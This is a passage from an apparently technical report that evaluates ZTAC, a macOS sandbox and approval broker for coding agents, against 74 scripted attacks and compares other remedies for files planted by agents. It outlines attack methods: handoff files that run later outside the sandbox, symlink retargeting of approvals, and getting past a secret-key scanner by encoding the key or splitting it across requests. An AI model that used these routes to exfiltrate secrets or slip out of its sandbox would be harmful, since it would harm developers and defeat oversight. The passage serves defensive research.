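The profile is deliberately stricter than the broker in some respects. A running script cannot request approval, so the profile denies anything the broker would have held for a person to approve. It also stops scripts from giving protected files new names or renaming the folders that contain them. Programs started by the broker have no network access. They also cannot start further processes, so no leftover process can alter the project while the broker checks a later request.

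Commey checked 52 combinations of path and type of access against both the broker and Seatbelt. All gave the intended result, including three where the broker and Seatbelt were meant to differ.

#### Approvals that work once

An approval in ZTAC applies to one cell, one exact request and one real target. It expires after ten minutes, and the broker accepts it only once. For an ordinary commit, the approval also covers the repository's current state, so the agent cannot add a file to the commit after the review.

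Commey learned the need for this from flaws in the system. In an earlier version, a reviewer could approve reading a test certificate through a link, and a script could then point the link at the project's passwords before the agent used the approval. NVIDIA recommends a similar rule for actions that break a sandbox's normal limits, and considers it inadequate to allow an action once and then let it run many times.

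### What the 74 attacks showed

Commey tested ZTAC with 74 scripted attacks and checked directly whether each achieved its goal, for example by looking for a marked secret in a server's log. *Handoff attacks* leave a file for another tool to run after the session. "Held" means ZTAC was waiting for a reviewer, who never responded.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Held for review | Successful handoff attacks, out of 8 |
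|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74 | 0 | 8 |
| List of allowed tools | 66 | 0 | 8 |
| The same list and a command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 8 |
| ZTAC's broker without the cell | 12 | 13 | 0 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 0 |

The command sandbox, which resembled those in current products, let programs write only to the project and a temporary folder, and it blocked the network. All eight handoff attacks still succeeded, because programs could plant files in the project that later ran outside the sandbox. ZTAC blocked three of the eight and held the other five for review.

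Eleven of the 74 attacks targeted signed requests or approvals, which the simpler set-ups did not have, so those set-ups were bound to fail against them. Excluding these attacks changes the results only slightly. Of the remaining 63 attacks, 45 succeeded against the command sandbox and 2 against ZTAC.

In both attacks that succeeded against ZTAC, the agent sent a secret key to a server it was allowed to contact. The broker scans outgoing requests for the usual formats of secret keys, but the agent had encoded the key in one case and split it between two requests in the other. This is a known limit of privilege ceilings that permit both reading private data and sending messages.

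The 14 held attacks count as contained only if the reviewer would have refused them. When Commey removed the approval step, 18 more attacks succeeded than with the full system, a larger increase than from removing any other single defence. Much of ZTAC's protection therefore depends on reviewers who may be tired or rushed, and Commey did not study how well they review. Showing them the real target should help, at least compared with the prompts that Wiz criticised.

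The suite also imitated the mechanisms of ten publicly disclosed incidents, including GhostApproval and several of Pillar's findings. All ten worked against the list of allowed tools, and six worked against the command sandbox. ZTAC blocked seven and held three.

### Costs and limits of the prototype

Commey also ran 46 ordinary operations, such as editing a file or running tests, and ZTAC completed 43 of them. A simulated reviewer answered 8 prompts, approving every request that ZTAC held. When Commey combined operations into longer workflows, 4 of 7 finished. The three failures involved creating a separate Python environment, running a build that starts other programs, and using a shortcut that commits all edited files at once.

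The build failure is probably the most serious for everyday use, because many build tools and test suites start other programs, and ZTAC blocks all of them. ZTAC would work for the failing-test job only if the tests run in a single process.

Speed is less of a problem. A request that does no work has a median delay of 4.0 milliseconds, mostly from saving a record that prevents replays. Starting Python takes 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8.0. But the broker handles one request at a time, so one slow program can delay every cell that shares the broker.

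Commey, the sole author, built ZTAC as a macOS prototype and also designed the attacks used to test it. The tests used one small Python project and scripted requests, and Commey has not yet connected ZTAC to an existing agent. Building the attack suite and reviewing the code exposed eight flaws in ZTAC, seven of them mismatches between a name and the object it referred to. Commey fixed all eight, but finding so many in a system designed to prevent such flaws suggests that others remain.

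A Linux version would need a different design because Landlock can allow access to a whole folder but cannot exclude one protected file inside it. The launcher would have to hide such files some other way.

### Comparing the remedies

ZTAC combines protected files with human review. Other ways to stop generated files from gaining privileges later each leave a different gap.

| Remedy | Where it works well | What it misses | Use so far |
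|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse writes to files that tools obey | Known hooks and settings | Unlisted tools, and files the task must change | Fixes for particular flaws |
| Run those tools in the sandbox too | Files that nobody thought to list | Work that needs the developer's full rights | Cloud agents, during a task |
| Label generated files | Files that move or lie unused for a time | Files whose label disappears or that tools do not check | Mostly prototypes for agents; signing exists for packages |
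| Review before promotion | Tests, build files and source code | Whatever the reviewer overlooks | Ordinary practice for much shared code |

### Protected configuration files

NVIDIA's advice is stricter than ZTAC's policy. NVIDIA recommends blocking every agent write to an application's configuration files, even if the user approves it, and letting people change those files only by hand. For sensitive files outside the project, it recommends an organisation-wide list of prohibitions that individual users cannot override. The decision then no longer depends on a tired reviewer, but someone has to do some manual work when a project needs a new hook.

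Such a list can be hard to enforce. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that surrounds a model, warns that a sandbox rule describes a path and not the file itself, so an agent might prepare a folder in an unprotected location and then move it into a protected one. ZTAC had such a flaw until Commey blocked renaming the folders as well as writing to the files. The guide recommends testing each protected path against renaming, moving and linking, as well as ordinary access.

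The list also has to be updated as new tools appear. Commey's rules cover the editors, agents and version-control files that were known to cause problems, but a new extension might act on a file that nobody has listed. Nor can a list block changes to test or build files that the agent has legitimate reasons to edit.

Cursor fixed several of the flaws that Pillar and Wiz reported in version 3.0, and Claude Code now finds the real target of a link and warns before writing to a sensitive file. A warning is weaker than a refusal because it relies on the user to read it. These changes also may not protect every file that another tool might act on.

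### Running the other tools in the sandbox

If the editor, its extensions and every hook run under the same limits as the agent, a planted file that runs later gets no more access than the agent has. In the formula at the start of this section, each A(r) is then inside C. This has a considerable advantage over a list of dangerous files, because nobody has to predict which files are dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues recommend it where possible for the helper programs that editors start. NVIDIA gives similar advice for the whole editor and adds that the editor should preferably run under a separate user account. These recommendations do not show how many developers work this way.

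Developers need more access than their agents, so an editor confined to one project could not deploy a release or open the developer's other work. Programs that have their own sandboxes also often fail inside another one. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* suggests retrying such a program outside the sandbox after an approval, but this gives the program back the access that the sandbox blocked. Background services such as Docker's can also still provide a way out of the sandbox, as one of Pillar's findings showed.

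Cloud agents already come close to this arrangement during a task. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), agents like Codex work on a separate copy of the files for each task, so one run cannot contaminate another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends discarding the environment afterwards, because a reused workspace lets one attempt affect the next through generated files, saved packages or processes still running.

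The protection ends when the agent's changes leave the cloud. A developer who downloads them and opens them in an ordinary editor is as exposed as one who ran the agent locally.

### Labels that travel with a file

If generated files carried a label, the operating system could apply the clamp whenever a program later tried to run one. Of the rights the file would otherwise run with, it would keep only those that are also in C.

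Cui and colleagues have built the tracking part of this. Their monitor labels the file itself, not its name, so it can still link a later reader to the agent after somebody renames the file. This worked in all 30 runs of each of four test set-ups. But the kernel keeps these labels in memory, so it loses them when the machine restarts or when it needs the memory for something else.

AgentLoupe, the system by Bao and colleagues, also records which exchange with the model led to the file. In their two demonstrations, it traced the scheduled script and the planted instruction back to the sessions that produced them. It increased the average time of three ordinary tasks by at most 8%. Both systems only observe, and Cui and colleagues leave blocking to future work.

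Blocking would be much harder because labels spread. An editor that opens one generated source file would become labelled and might lose access to everything outside the agent's ceiling. Bao and colleagues limit the spread by starting a new label for each independent request to the model, but they have not measured how often labels reach programs they shouldn't or miss ones they should reach. A wrong label that is only a nuisance in a log could stop the developer's work if it blocked access.

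It may be more practical for a tool to refuse only to run hooks that no person wrote or approved, while still opening generated source code as usual. This would follow a principle in *AGATE* (2026), which distinguishes between three kinds of content (content from approved sources, other content that enters a session, and files the agent wrote) and states that "agent authorship does not create authority to execute or export content". Pillar has a commercial reason to favour labels because it sells a product that records what an agent wrote, which program outside the sandbox read it, and whether anything then ran. The record could still be useful after an incident.

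#### Signatures and quarantine marks

Labels stored in one machine's kernel do not follow a file to a build server, but *signed build provenance*, a signed statement of where the file came from and how it was built, can. Zou and colleagues mention a sandboxing tool called nono that supports signing bundles of agent instructions. A program that checked such a signature could presumably refuse an instruction file that an agent had altered.

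A valid signature does not show that a file is safe. Maher (2026), in *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust*, notes that a self-spreading attack on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, had valid provenance. If a hijacked agent changes the source code before an uncompromised build server compiles it, the server will still produce a valid signature. The signature would help to enforce a ceiling only if it also recorded that a generator wrote the code, and if the programs that later handle the file used that record to limit its access.

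macOS and Windows can put a simpler label, called a *quarantine mark*, on a file from the internet, then check the file or warn the user before it opens as a program. A launcher could mark generated files the same way. But these checks mainly cover programs that a user opens, and an editor or interpreter that reads a marked script may not check the mark. There is little published evidence that coding agents rely on quarantine marks to limit what their files can do later.

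### Review before promotion

The remaining remedy is to keep generated files separate until someone accepts them. This suits tests, build files and source code, which cannot simply be forbidden under the other remedies. The Sandlock sandbox can already hold back file changes, and Commey mentions YoloFS, a research file system that stages an agent's changes so a person can inspect or undo them.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* divides the work among three components. The agent proposes a change, a controller runs it in a sandbox, and a separate release controller updates anything outside the sandbox only if the result is acceptable, so the agent never has the authority to promote its own work. However, the test result alone should not determine whether a change is released, because the agent may have written some of the tests.

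The review has to happen before the file reaches a place where other tools will find it. Wiz found that Windsurf and Amazon Q wrote their changes to disk first and then let the user reverse them, so another program could act on a change before the user rejected it. The reviewer also has to approve the exact content that will be promoted, as with a Terraform plan.

Many software teams already review changes before adding them to a shared project, so this remedy needs less new machinery than labels do. But review often starts too late. Build servers commonly run a proposed change to test it for the reviewer, so a hostile test would run before anyone has read it. For the failing-test job, the build server should run the agent's version in a disposable sandbox, without deployment credentials, until a person has accepted the change.
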